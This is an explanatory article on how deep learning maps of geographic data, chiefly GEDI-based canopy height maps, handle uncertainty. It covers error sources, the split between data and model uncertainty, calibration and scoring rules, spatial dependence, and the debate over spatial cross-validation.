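# Uncertainty in deep learning models for geographic data

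## Uncertainty in geographic data and the terms used to describe it

Geographic data describe places, such as the brightness of a patch of ground in a satellite image, the reading of an air-quality sensor or the carbon content of a soil sample. Nobody can take measurements everywhere, so mapmakers predict the missing values, and many now use deep learning to do it. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights, on places where both an image and a measurement exist, then apply it to places where only the image exists. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (Koldasbayeva, Tregubova and colleagues, 2023) reviews this kind of mapping and lists forests, flood risk, soil carbon and invasive species among its subjects. Several of these maps are used directly in public policy. Every value on them is an estimate,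 and its uncertainty is the range of other values that could plausibly be true.

Canopy height is a good running example. *Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) defines the task as predicting the height of (usually) the tallest tree in each pixel of a satellite image. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) uses a network that takes twelve monthly images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and a yearly radar composite, and returns a height for every pixel in a 256 by 256 square. The known answers, or labels, come from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that fires pulses at the ground and records the reflected light. Each pulse lights a circle about 25 m across, called a footprint. Only a few pixels in any image have a label. At those pixels, training compares the network's output with GEDI's height and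 adjusts the weights to make the residuals (observed value minus prediction) small. The finished map has a height for every pixel, including those GEDI never sampled.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Position is the most basic source of uncertainty. GEDI's reported location accuracy is about 10.2 m (one standard deviation), so a reading can easily belong to an adjacent pixel. This hardly matters inside a large stand of even height, but at a forest edge it can assign a tall tree's height to a wheat field. Finer maps have the same problem at a smaller scale. *CHMv2* (Brandt, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a global canopy height map with 1 m pixels, whose labels came from lasers on aircraft. Images and labels were misaligned by at least five pixels in 53% of the samples in its satellite training set, compared with 6.4% in another set built from aerial photographs of the United States.

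The measurement adds its own errors. GEDI records a curve of reflected energy, in which software has to identify the ground and the top of the canopy. In dense tropical forest, little light reaches the ground and returns, so the ground is hard to detect. On a steep slope, the footprint covers ground at several elevations, which makes the inferred height too large, and even bare rock can be given a tree height. Schrödter and colleagues also found labels above 30 m on cropland. Mapmakers therefore filter the shots heavily. *Residual Kriging for Regional-Scale Canopy Height Mapping* (Lahssini, le Maire and colleagues, 2025) started with 11.8 million GEDI shots over French Guiana and kept 2.1 million, or 18%.

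Heuvelink, in *Propagation of error in spatial modelling with GIS*, sets out the usual formal treatment of such errors (GIS, or geographic information systems, are software for storing and analysing maps). The error at a location is the true value minus the value on the map. If groundwater holds 68.6 g of nitrate per cubic metre and the map shows 62.9, the error is 5.7. In practice nobody knows the true value, so Heuvelink treats the error at each location as a random variable with a mean and a standard deviation, and the errors at any two locations have a correlation.

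Scale and generalisation also contribute to uncertainty. A GEDI footprint covers about 490 square metres, the area of nearly five 10 m pixels, yet Lahssini and colleagues had to assign each reading to the single pixel at its centre. "Canopy height" also has more than one definition. One global map uses the 95th percentile of GEDI's height profile and another uses the 98th, while airborne data are often summarised as the maximum height within a cell. Two maps can therefore give different heights for the same pixel without either being wrong.

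Geographic data also have gaps. GEDI samples only about 4% of the Earth's surface, with footprints 60 m apart along a track and tracks roughly 600 m apart. Airborne lasers give much denser data but cover few places. Brandt and colleagues cite a review in which 90% of the studies that combined laser and satellite data concentrated on North America, Europe and Asia.

Processing also adds uncertainty. Before training, Lahssini and colleagues resampled layers from resolutions of 20, 25 and 30 m to a 10 m grid by copying the nearest value, which aligns the layers but adds no information. Images and laser surveys often differ in date by months or years, and the forest may have been felled in between. Fisher's *Models of uncertainty in spatial data* also lists more mundane causes, such as miscoded entries and rounding.

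All of this assumes a true value, but many kinds of geographic data have none that everybody accepts. Goodchild (2020), in *How well do we really know the world?*, observes that two experts who map the same soils independently will not draw identical maps. Fisher distinguishes two reasons for this. A class can be vague. If "oak woodland" requires some threshold percentage of oaks, a wood that falls one per cent short is hardly different from one that qualifies, and natural vegetation rarely changes type at a sharp line. Or the classification can be ambiguous, because two schemes put the same well-defined object in different classes. According to Goodchild, cases like these led the field to broaden its subject from error to uncertainty. They also limit what any method can deliver, because one cannot count how often a predicted soil class is correct until somebody decides whose soil map is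 the standard (often an existing map is treated as the truth). Canopy height mostly avoids the problem, which is one reason to prefer it as an example.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

People who work with neural networks usually classify uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise, measurement error or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameters are right, and more or better data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning for Spatiotemporal Data* (He and Jiang, 2023) traces model uncertainty to three causes: the best network design is unknown, training may not find the best weights, and people may apply the network in places that differ from those in its training data.

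Suppose GEDI heights over one type of pixel scatter by 4 m around their average. A thousand more footprints would make the estimate of the average more precise, which lowers model uncertainty, but the 4 m scatter, which is data uncertainty, would remain. For a forest type with very few footprints, the average itself is also uncertain.

The division between data uncertainty and model uncertainty depends on which variables are measured. Lahssini and colleagues explain that optical images saturate in dense tropical forest, so beyond a certain height they are no longer sensitive to further differences. A network that receives only optical images may therefore get the same input for a 30 m stand and a 45 m stand, and the difference in height looks like noise. Part of that noise becomes predictable if the network also receives a variable that separates the stands. The French Guiana network, for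 example, also receives radar signals and the height of the ground above the nearest drainage. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, gives the practical rule that more samples reduce model uncertainty, while more measured features per sample reduce data uncertainty on average but can increase model uncertainty. Goodchild, by contrast, counts missing variables as uncertainty in the model from the start.

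This dispute is partly about words. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that a correctable weakness of the model can count as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on the definition and the class of models one starts with. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises the more substantive objection that some model uncertainty remains however much data one collects from the setting where the model is used, and only data from elsewhere will remove it. GEDI's overestimates on steep slopes are a plausible geographic example, since ten million more shots from the same instrument would repeat the bias, while a modest airborne survey could expose it. The two terms remain useful if one specifies which inputs the network receives and what kind of additional data one has in mind.

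### Prediction intervals, coverage and calibration

A common way to state uncertainty is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a given probability, such as 18 to 26 m with 90% probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their prediction intervals. Anyone with labels that were not used in training can estimate it by counting how many fall inside.

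Schrödter and colleagues tested the 90% intervals of a global canopy height map that Lang and colleagues published in 2023, and found that they contained 64% of the GEDI labels in the test set. Schrödter and colleagues' own 90% intervals contained 88% and were about half as wide on average (6.5 m against 12.8 m). Any such comparison should include width, because an interval from 0 to 100 m would contain nearly every label without being useful.

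Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over a named set of cases, and it can vary a good deal with the set. Schrödter and colleagues' network is well calibrated over all the test pixels but badly calibrated over tall forest. Its 80% intervals covered about 78% of labels away from forest edges but only 70% at the edges. For trees taller than 30 m, its 95% quantile, the height that should exceed the label 95 times in 100, exceeded it less than 70% of the time. These figures use GEDI labels in place of true heights, so good coverage here means that the interval usually contains the height GEDI would report, including any error.

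### Spatial dependence and spatial heterogeneity

Standard statistical learning assumes that observations are independent and come from a single distribution. Wang, Luo and Mai (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations and Challenges for GeoAI*, identify features of spatial data that challenge this assumption, including dependence and heterogeneity.

Spatial dependence, also called spatial autocorrelation, is the tendency of nearby values, and nearby errors, to be more alike than distant ones. It makes it possible to fill in the unmeasured parts of a map, and kriging, a classical method that predicts a value from its measured neighbours, uses it directly. Dependence in the data can also come from the instrument rather than the landscape. GEDI's position errors, for example, tend to be constant along a track. In French Guiana, Lahssini and colleagues found that the network's residuals were still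 alike at nearby locations and also contained periodic patterns, which they attribute to GEDI's mixture of full-power and half-power beams and the direction of its tracks. A method that treats every such pattern as forest structure will reproduce effects of the instrument in the map.

Spatial heterogeneity is the variation of conditions and relationships from place to place, so a model fitted in one region may fail in another. The model behind the predecessor of the CHMv2 map was trained on airborne laser data collected only in the United States, then applied to the whole world with a coarse correction from GEDI. Brandt and colleagues cite a later evaluation that found the map's canopy heights markedly too low in parts of California, New Zealand and Switzerland. California is in the United States, so distance from the training data cannot fully explain the errors. Goodchild asks how much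 of a difference in results between two areas is due to heterogeneity and how much to uncertainty in the data.

A geography-informed method uses location, distance or known regularities such as these in its design, training or testing. Elevation data show how much can depend on them. Goodchild points out that digital elevation models are commonly wrong by metres, perhaps by as much as ten, and that people nevertheless compute usable slopes from them by subtracting neighbouring elevations. Heuvelink's formula for combining errors shows how this is possible. Take two neighbouring cells a distance d apart, whose elevation errors each have standard deviation σ and have correlation r with each other. The slope is the difference in elevation divided by d. The variance of the error in that difference is σ² + σ² − 2rσ², so the standard deviation of the slope error is

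σ √(2(1 − r)) / d

Suppose the elevation errors in two neighboring cells have a standard deviation σ of 5 m, and the distance d between the cells is 30 m. If the errors are independent, their correlation r is 0 and the slope error is 5 × 1.414 / 30 = 0.236. A hillside that climbs 10 m in every 100 m has a slope of 0.10, so the error is more than twice the slope. If r is 0.99, the slope error drops to 5 × 0.141 / 30 = 0.024, and the slope is clearly detectable. The individual elevations are no more accurate, but both are wrong by nearly the same amount, and subtraction removes the shared error. A preliminary study in the *Proceedings, XXth congress (Part 4)* of the International Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing found the same effect on real terrain, and it was larger in undulating country than in flat country.

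The benefit shrinks as the points move apart. xDEM's *Uncertainty analysis*, a guide to software for elevation models, gives an example in which random errors at points 1 km apart have a correlation of about 15%. With that correlation and σ still at 5 m, the difference between two elevations has an error of 6.5 m, only slightly less than the 7.1 m for independent errors.

For averages and totals, dependence does harm. Independent errors largely cancel when one averages many of them, whereas shared errors stay. The effective sample size measures the loss: it is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. Alegría, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data*, give a widely used definition, due to Griffith, which compares the variance of the sample mean with and without correlation. One divides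 n² by the sum of the correlations over all ordered pairs of observations, each observation's correlation of 1 with itself included. When every two different observations have the same correlation r, that sum is n + n(n − 1)r, and the result is the formula that also appears in *Kriging for large datasets via penalized neighbor selection* (2026):

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective sample size is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, and it falls quickly as r rises from 0. Even a correlation of 0.01, which most people would ignore, reduces 1,000 observations to the equivalent of about 91 independent ones. If each has an error of 5 m, the error of their average is 0.52 m instead of 0.16 m. Collecting more observations with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which here is 100. At r = 0.99, the correlation that made the slope accurate, 1,000 elevations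 are equivalent to about one, and their average is still uncertain by almost 5 m. Real correlations usually weaken with distance, so the effective sample size of an actual dataset depends on how the points lie, which the general definition allows for.

Coverage is also an average, of hits and misses, so the same arithmetic applies. The test set of Schrödter and colleagues holds about 49,000 labels, but they come from only 250 image patches, or roughly 196 per patch. If hits and misses within a patch had a correlation of 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, and the patches were independent, the 49,000 labels would be equivalent to about 2,400 independent labels.

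## Why standard deep learning leaves data uncertainty out

Most networks that make maps are trained in much the same way. For example, Pauls, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Canopy Height at Scale*, trained a network to map canopy height globally with 10 m pixels. The input is a square of 512 by 512 pixels with 14 numbers for each pixel, four from radar and ten from optical images. The output is one height per pixel. The labels are GEDI heights, and each square has about 10 to 400 of them. The team used 80% of 100,000 squares for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing.

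### The training loop

Write xᵢ for the input at the i-th labelled pixel, yᵢ for its label, w for the network's weights and f(xᵢ; w) for its output. A loss function ℓ turns each residual into a penalty, and training looks for weights that make the average penalty small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))

The simplest penalty is the squared residual. Pauls and colleagues use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few absurd labels do less damage. Gradient descent then repeats one step many times. It computes the slope of L with respect to every weight on a small batch of examples (here 32 squares) and moves each weight a little way downhill:

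w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where η sets the size of the step. The optimiser in this case, AdamW, refines the rule but follows the same idea. At the end the team keeps the final weights and applies them to the whole of the Earth's land.

The labels enter this loop as plain numbers, with no measure of their uncertainty. A GEDI height that is probably right to within a metre and one that could be 15 m out have the same influence if their residuals are the same. Pauls and colleagues changed the loss to allow for errors in GEDI's positions. Each track of GEDI shots may move by up to one pixel in any direction, including diagonally, and the loss counts only the best-fitting of the nine possible positions. This makes the network less likely to learn to put tall trees in wheat fields. But it still outputs a single height, so the map doesn't show the uncertainty about position. Sialelli, Young and colleagues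 (2026), in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, point out that most standard losses assume labels without noise. Uncertainty estimates based on such a loss therefore mix label noise with the model's own errors.

The loop also treats the inputs as exact. The 2024 map's radar input is the median of all the images from one leafy season. Heavy rain can disturb radar readings, so some pixels will have varied a lot over that season and others hardly at all. The network still receives the same radar input for any two pixels with the same median. Mapmakers could perturb the inputs at random, rerun the network and see how much the heights change. Sialelli and colleagues say that they rarely do this, because it takes a lot of computation and because nobody knows the distributions of the input errors very well.

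The loss also mostly ignores dependence between labels. L is a plain sum, with no term for the chance that two GEDI shots 60 m apart share an error. The rule about positions is a partial exception because it moves a whole track at once. The team also keeps only one set of weights. Training from a different random start would have produced other weights with about the same loss but somewhat different heights, especially in regions unlike the training data. That disagreement is a sign of model uncertainty, and the team cannot observe it with a single set of weights.

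A standard model's output omits data uncertainty even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the 30 m and 45 m stands that look the same in optical images are equally common. The prediction that minimizes mean squared error is then 37.5 m, which is 7.5 m from the true height of either stand. This error keeps the training loss above zero, but the map shows only the 37.5 m prediction.

### Records or samples

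Hu, Goodchild and colleagues (2024) write in *A five-year milestone* that AI models often give a single value partly because they treat training data as simple records, whereas most statistical models treat data as samples drawn from distributions. For example, a pixel's height might be recorded as 22 m, but treated as a sample, that value is only one of the heights GEDI might have returned for a pixel like this one, perhaps 22 m on this pass and 19 m on the next, which raises the question of how widely those heights spread. The article reports on a conference panel, and the explanation is a single sentence in the organisers' comments that the article does not test.

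There is a good objection to it. Suppose that each label follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution centred on the network's output, with the same standard deviation σ everywhere, and that the errors are independent. The probability density of all the labels together, called the likelihood, is then the product of N Gaussian densities. Minus its logarithm is

N log(σ√(2π)) + (1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

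Only the second term contains the weights, and for any fixed σ the weights that minimise it also minimise squared error. So training with squared error implicitly fits a Gaussian distribution to the labels. The Huber loss corresponds to a distribution with a Gaussian middle and heavier tails. The link to probability is even clearer in classification. A network that sorts pixels into forest, crop and water usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so its output is itself a probability distribution. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, and that probability is again a likelihood.

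The objection is mathematically correct, so neural networks do have a distribution behind them. Ordinary linear regression minimises the same squared error, but a statistician then estimates σ from the residuals, works out how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and reports an interval. Somebody training a network usually stops at the prediction. Hu and colleagues are therefore right about practice, but the loss function is not the cause.

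The missing σ is easy to recover. The value that minimises the expression above is the square root of the average squared residual, or root mean squared error (RMSE), which most papers on canopy height already report. It should be computed from held-out labels, because a flexible network's training residuals can be misleadingly small. For the 2024 map, the RMSE is 4.73 m. If the Gaussian assumption held, a 90% prediction interval for every pixel would be the mapped height plus or minus 1.645 × 4.73, or 7.8 m. This interval is too wide for a wheat field, where it extends to almost 8 m below the ground, and too narrow for trees, since the RMSE over labels taller than 5 m is 6.72 m. A network that predicts its own variance can avoid using a single σ, but standard training does not fit a variance.

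The Gaussian shape is doubtful too. For Gaussian errors centred on zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. *ECHOSAT* (Pauls, Schrödter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer map by much the same group, covering each year from 2018 to 2024. For 2020, leaving out labels below 5 m, its mean absolute error is 5.85 m and its RMSE is 10.87 m, a ratio of 1.86. A modest number of very large errors must account for much of the RMSE. The team thinks many of them come from bad labels, such as GEDI readings of 0 m where the laser failed to penetrate a canopy more than 30 m high.

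The independence assumption is the most serious problem for geographic data. Multiplying the N densities is valid only if the errors are independent given the inputs, but Lahssini and colleagues found that nearby residuals in French Guiana were similar even after accounting for the inputs. This may not affect the predicted heights much, but it will distort any estimate of their precision. In the earlier example of 1,000 weakly correlated observations, a standard error that assumed independence would be less than a third of the true one. Methods that use this likelihood to estimate model uncertainty, including Bayesian networks, will have the same problem unless the likelihood is changed.

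Softmax probabilities can also be overconfident. Once a network classifies its training labels correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of those labels closer to 1. The penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99. This does not ensure that, outside the training data, 99% of pixels with a predicted probability of 0.99 are classified correctly. Sialelli and colleagues describe raw softmax probabilities as usually miscalibrated and modern networks as systematically overconfident. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, warn that an output between 0 and 1 is not automatically a trustworthy probability.

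### Accuracy, cost and habit

If a rough σ is so easy to obtain, teams that don't publish one are either choosing not to or not thinking of it. One likely reason is that researchers compare maps in ways that give no credit for work on uncertainty. The ECHOSAT team, for example, ranks five global maps by mean absolute error, RMSE and similar measures, all of which use only the predicted height. One of the five, the 2023 map by Lang and colleagues, comes with an uncertainty estimate from ten networks. It places third by mean absolute error, and its rank is unaffected by either the uncertainty estimate or the poor coverage that Schrödter and colleagues found in its intervals.

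Computing time is another reason, and a substantial one for model uncertainty. Training ECHOSAT took about a week on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (the processors that run neural networks), or roughly 1,300 GPU-hours, so training an ensemble of ten such networks would take about ten weeks on the same machine. Applying the network to the whole world for the 2024 map took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and ten networks would take about 15,000. Converting the finished map into files that people can browse took another 81,000 hours on ordinary processors, and each additional layer would need the same conversion.

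These figures do not explain why data uncertainty is left out, though, because a second output for the variance adds almost no computation to training or prediction, and a single global σ adds none. The extra computation may justify not training ten networks, but it is a weak reason for publishing no uncertainty at all.

Mapmakers have also long treated their sources as correct. In the mid-1960s, Roger Tomlinson and IBM designed the first geographic information system, for Canada. According to Goodchild, they chose to treat the paper maps they used as the truth and made no allowance for uncertainty. People still make this assumption about vector data, which store a map as points, lines and areas. They commonly check a vector database against the paper map it came from, not against the ground. Pauls and colleagues seem to treat GEDI's heights in a similar way. They call the heights ground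 truth and score every map against them, but also list systematic noise in those heights among ECHOSAT's limitations.

The resemblance does not prove that one habit came from the other, because machine learning researchers had their own reasons to trust labels. Their field developed on problems where the label is usually correct (a photograph labelled "cat" nearly always shows a cat). The history is better evidence of how much users want information about uncertainty. Goodchild suggests that much of the emotional satisfaction of maps may come from their lack of uncertainty. He adds that users of geographic software are often reluctant to acknowledge uncertainty, and that the mainstream packages give little help to those who want to.

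### What models and maps provided in 2026

The most systematic count concerns geospatial foundation models, large networks that developers train once on a big archive of satellite data and others then adapt to particular tasks. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) rated 89 of them. They did not assess 26 any further because the developers had not released trained weights. None of the other 63 had a documented way of estimating uncertainty, although 96.8% came with the code and data needed to reproduce their benchmark scores. The 63 include Google's AlphaEarth and IBM and NASA's Prithvi, which are otherwise among the easiest to use.

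A model met the criterion only if it came with working, documented code that gave an uncertainty for each prediction or pixel. A model with an undocumented feature would have failed. The ratings were made between October 2025 and January 2026, so they miss anything newer. Many of these models return an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a place, and leave the prediction to a smaller model that the user trains. Young and colleagues concede that this makes it harder to say where the uncertainty should come in. They still judge the gap to be "one of priority rather than feasibility", because methods such as ensembles and calibrated intervals are well established.

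Other kinds of models do a little better. Farajpoor and Narimani examined 137 studies that applied deep learning to floods, fires, droughts and other hazards. Sixteen used some method to address uncertainty, and only two explicitly calibrated their probabilities. The main exception is weather forecasting, where models such as GenCast produce probabilistic forecasts.

Young and colleagues also ran a pilot survey of 11 researchers at one conservation monitoring centre. Ten answered a question about what would matter most for trusting an AI output in a publication or policy recommendation. Five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, three chose high accuracy on benchmarks, one chose agreement with expert knowledge, and one chose explanations of the model's reasoning.

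This evidence is weak. The ten respondents were not a random sample of all users, and even if they had been, five out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The same respondents gave benchmark performance an average importance of 6.0 out of 7, so they also consider it important. Young and colleagues conclude that trust requires calibration, but the option respondents were given was a display of confidence, which may not be calibrated.

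WorldCereal, a system that maps the world's cropland and crop types, already shows users a confidence score for each pixel. It uses decision trees rather than a neural network, but its probabilities raise the same difficulty as those from a softmax. The score is the probability of the winning class, rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100. A pixel with a 90% probability of being cropland therefore scores 80. According to Sialelli and colleagues, WorldCereal's developers state that the score "does not reflect actual accuracy". The developers did check the cropland map against a random sample of sites, which gives users a sound figure for its accuracy over large areas, but they cannot tell from that figure how often pixels with a score of 80 are right.

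Sialelli and colleagues' other main example is ECHOSAT, which has no per-pixel uncertainty. This omission matters more than it would for a single-year map because ECHOSAT is meant to show forests growing and shrinking. Pauls and colleagues acknowledge that a year's growth is often smaller than the uncertainty in the model and data, but users cannot tell from the map where this is the case.

The training may also make the heights look more certain than they are. It first fits yearly heights to the GEDI labels, then fits a straight line through each pixel's seven heights and trains the final output to follow that line. The slope is limited to a plausible range, such as 0 to 3 m a year. If the height falls sharply enough to suggest logging or fire, the training fits one line before the fall and another after it. This step removes most of the yearly scatter around the line, which would have given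 a crude indication of noise. GEDI's repeat coverage is too sparse to check the remaining growth trend.

Ignorance of the methods cannot be the reason. Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, who all worked on ECHOSAT, also wrote the 2026 paper on quantile regression, whose network produces a prediction interval for every pixel with little extra computation. Governments also need uncertainty estimates. Sialelli and colleagues note that international climate reporting, including the United Nations' REDD+ scheme for forests, requires countries to quantify the uncertainty of their estimates of changes in forest carbon. A country using ECHOSAT for this would have to work out the uncertainty itself.

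## How calibration is checked when the data are spatial

Anyone who publishes prediction intervals should show that they contain the true value as often as claimed. Measuring this coverage on held-out labels is simple, but with spatial data the result depends on where those labels are, and mapmakers have argued for about twenty years over how to choose them.

### Coverage and width

In *Validation of uncertainty predictions in digital soil mapping*, Schmidinger and Heuvelink (2023) compared five models of soil pH using 2,016 samples from Germany and the Benelux countries. They trained each model on a random three quarters of the samples, tested it on the rest and repeated this 25 times. Four of the models use map layers such as climate, vegetation and rock type. The fifth, a null model, ignores these layers and predicts the same distribution for every location, that of all pH values in the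 training set, so its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

The null model's coverage was close to the stated level throughout, because a random quarter of the samples has much the same distribution as the other three quarters. But this didn't make its intervals useful. They were on average 36% wider than those of the other models, and a farmer couldn't use them to distinguish one field in the region from another.

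Coverage can also miss a bias to one side, which checking each quantile separately would reveal. A 90% interval should have 5% of labels below it and 5% above. If both ends are slightly too high, there may be 9% below and 1% above, and coverage is still 90%. When Schmidinger and Heuvelink mapped organic carbon with a form of kriging, the 10% intervals contained about 11% of the labels. But 49% of labels lay below the 45% quantile and 60% lay below the 55% quantile, so both ends were too high.

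A reliability diagram checks calibration at many levels at once. It plots coverage against stated probability for a range of intervals, for example from 10% to 99%, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. One of the five soil models, a small neural network that predicts quantiles, stayed near the diagonal up to the 60% interval, so checking only the 50% interval would not have revealed a problem. At higher levels its coverage fell below the stated probability, and its 99% intervals contained only about 79% of the labels.

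The probability integral transform does the same job without choosing any levels. For each label yᵢ, one finds its percentile in the distribution Fᵢ that the model predicted for that location:

pᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ)

If the predicted distributions are right, a tenth of the labels fall in each tenth of the percentiles, and a histogram of the pᵢ is flat. A U shape means too many labels fall in the tails, so the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted to one side. The neural network had about 15% of the labels in each end bin instead of 10%. The null model's histogram was nearly flat, so this test does not detect useless predictions either.

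### Scores that reward narrow intervals

To compare models, one needs a score that penalises both width and misses. The interval score adds the two. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y lies outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, and each metre by which the true height falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval of 18 to 26 m scores 8 if the tree is 22 m tall and 48 if it is 28 m tall. An interval of 0 to 100 m always scores 100. A model cannot improve its expected score by reporting quantiles other than those of its predictive distribution.

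The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

Here F(t) is the predicted probability that the value is at most t, and 1{t ≥ y}, which represents perfect knowledge, is 0 below the observed value y and 1 from there on. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves and has the same units as the quantity being predicted. For example, a Gaussian prediction of 22 m with a standard deviation of 4 m scores 0.93 m if the label is 22 m and 5.8 m if it is 30 m. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the same two labels score 0.23 m and 7.4 m, so overconfidence improves the score only when the predicted value is close to the label.

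For a map that gives one height per pixel, F is also a single jump, and the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. Maps with and without uncertainty estimates can therefore be compared on the same scale. If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a map without uncertainty estimates has an average score of 0.80σ, and attaching the correct σ lowers this to 0.56σ. Ranking canopy height maps by CRPS instead of mean absolute error would therefore give credit for good uncertainty estimates.

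On the soil data, the null model had the worst CRPS, and the two models based on random forests (large collections of decision trees) had the best. However, one of those two had intervals that were somewhat too wide, with coverage up to 5 points above the stated level. Because a model can score well without being well calibrated, the CRPS is best reported alongside a reliability diagram.

### Probabilities for classes

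A map of cropland has no intervals to check, only a probability for each class. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the test pixels into bins by the probability of the predicted class, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In each bin b, one compares the average probability, conf(b), with the share of pixels that the model classified correctly, acc(b), and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pixels n_b:

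ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose 600 pixels have an average probability of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while another 400 have an average of 0.70 and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Plotting each bin's accuracy, acc(b), against its average confidence, conf(b), gives a reliability diagram for a classifier. WorldCereal's users could use one to see how often pixels with a confidence score of 80 are correct.

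A useless model can have a perfect expected calibration error, just as it can have perfect coverage. If 70% of the land is not cropland, a classifier that gives every pixel a 0.7 probability of being "not cropland" has an error of zero. The error also depends on the choice of bins, and the usual version considers only the most probable class. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (1 or 0), penalises uninformative predictions, much as the CRPS does.

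### Which locations the average describes

All these measures are averages over test points. Suppose a map's 90% intervals cover 97% of the true values in a densely sampled region and 74% in a sparsely sampled one. If 70% of the test points lie in the dense region, total coverage is 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 74 = 90%, exactly as intended. But if the dense region is only 30% of the map, coverage over the map is 0.3 × 97 + 0.7 × 74 = 81%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the test points and the second describes the map. Somebody who works only in the sparse region should expect 74%. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with its target population, the set of locations it is supposed to describe.

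Real test sets can differ from the map at least this much. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) used 503 stations that measure nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) in Germany, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. For canopy height, some regions have no GEDI labels at all, because GEDI observes only between 51.6° north and 51.6° south, as Sialelli and colleagues note. Tests on GEDI labels therefore can't show how well the intervals of a global map work in Scandinavia or most of Canada.

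The cleanest solution is a probability sample of the map, in which every pixel has a nonzero chance of selection and that chance is known for the pixels selected. If all pixels have the same chance, coverage among the sampled pixels is an unbiased estimate of coverage over the map. If the chances differ, one weights each sampled pixel by the inverse of its chance. The method requires no assumptions about the model or about spatial dependence, but someone has to visit and measure the selected places, even those in swamps or on private land. ISRIC, a soil information centre, acknowledges that the cost often rules this out.

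### Random and spatial cross-validation

Most mapmakers therefore test on data they already have. In random cross-validation, they divide the data at random into, say, ten parts, or folds. They train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat until every fold has served as the test set. Large networks take too long to train ten times, so teams that use them usually hold out one test set instead, but they still have to decide where it should be. Sialelli and colleagues warn that training and test sets can overlap on the ground even when the split looks spatial, as it does when it follows the tile grid of the Sentinel-2 images.

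Spatial cross-validation keeps training and test locations apart. One can divide the map into blocks and hold out one block at a time, or delete all training points within some distance of each test point. Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, describe the second approach and call the empty ring a dead zone. They tested it on Finnish data about how fast water passes through soil and how badly forest harvesters damage the ground. Ordinary cross-validation was up to 40% more optimistic. Having less training data could by itself explain a worse result, so they also tried deleting the same number of points at random, which made a negligible difference.

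Supporters of spatial cross-validation argue that a random split is too easy a test. Field data often come in clusters, so with random folds nearly every test point has training points close by, but most of the map does not. A model can then score well by reproducing local patterns that don't help it predict elsewhere. Measured accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of test. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which R², roughly the share of variation explained, ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. For a global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms), R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones.

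### The case against spatial cross-validation

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, disagreed and ran an experiment to show why. They took an existing map of forest biomass for a rectangle of 928 by 1,642 km in the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 points from it, trained a random forest on them and predicted the rest. This let them compute the true RMSE over the whole map and compare it with the estimate from each kind of test. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs.

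Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the 500 points were spread out at random or on a regular grid, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic in all three designs, especially the one with a dead zone, which severely overestimated the error every time. A separate random sample of the map gave unbiased estimates with little variation.

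The size of the dead zone explains much of the result. Wadoux and colleagues followed the central African study and set the radius to 350 km, slightly more than the distance over which biomass values are correlated. But with 500 points scattered at random over that rectangle, the average pixel is only about 28 km from the nearest point. The test measured how well the model predicts more than 350 km from the nearest training point, and hardly any pixel on such a map is that far from one.

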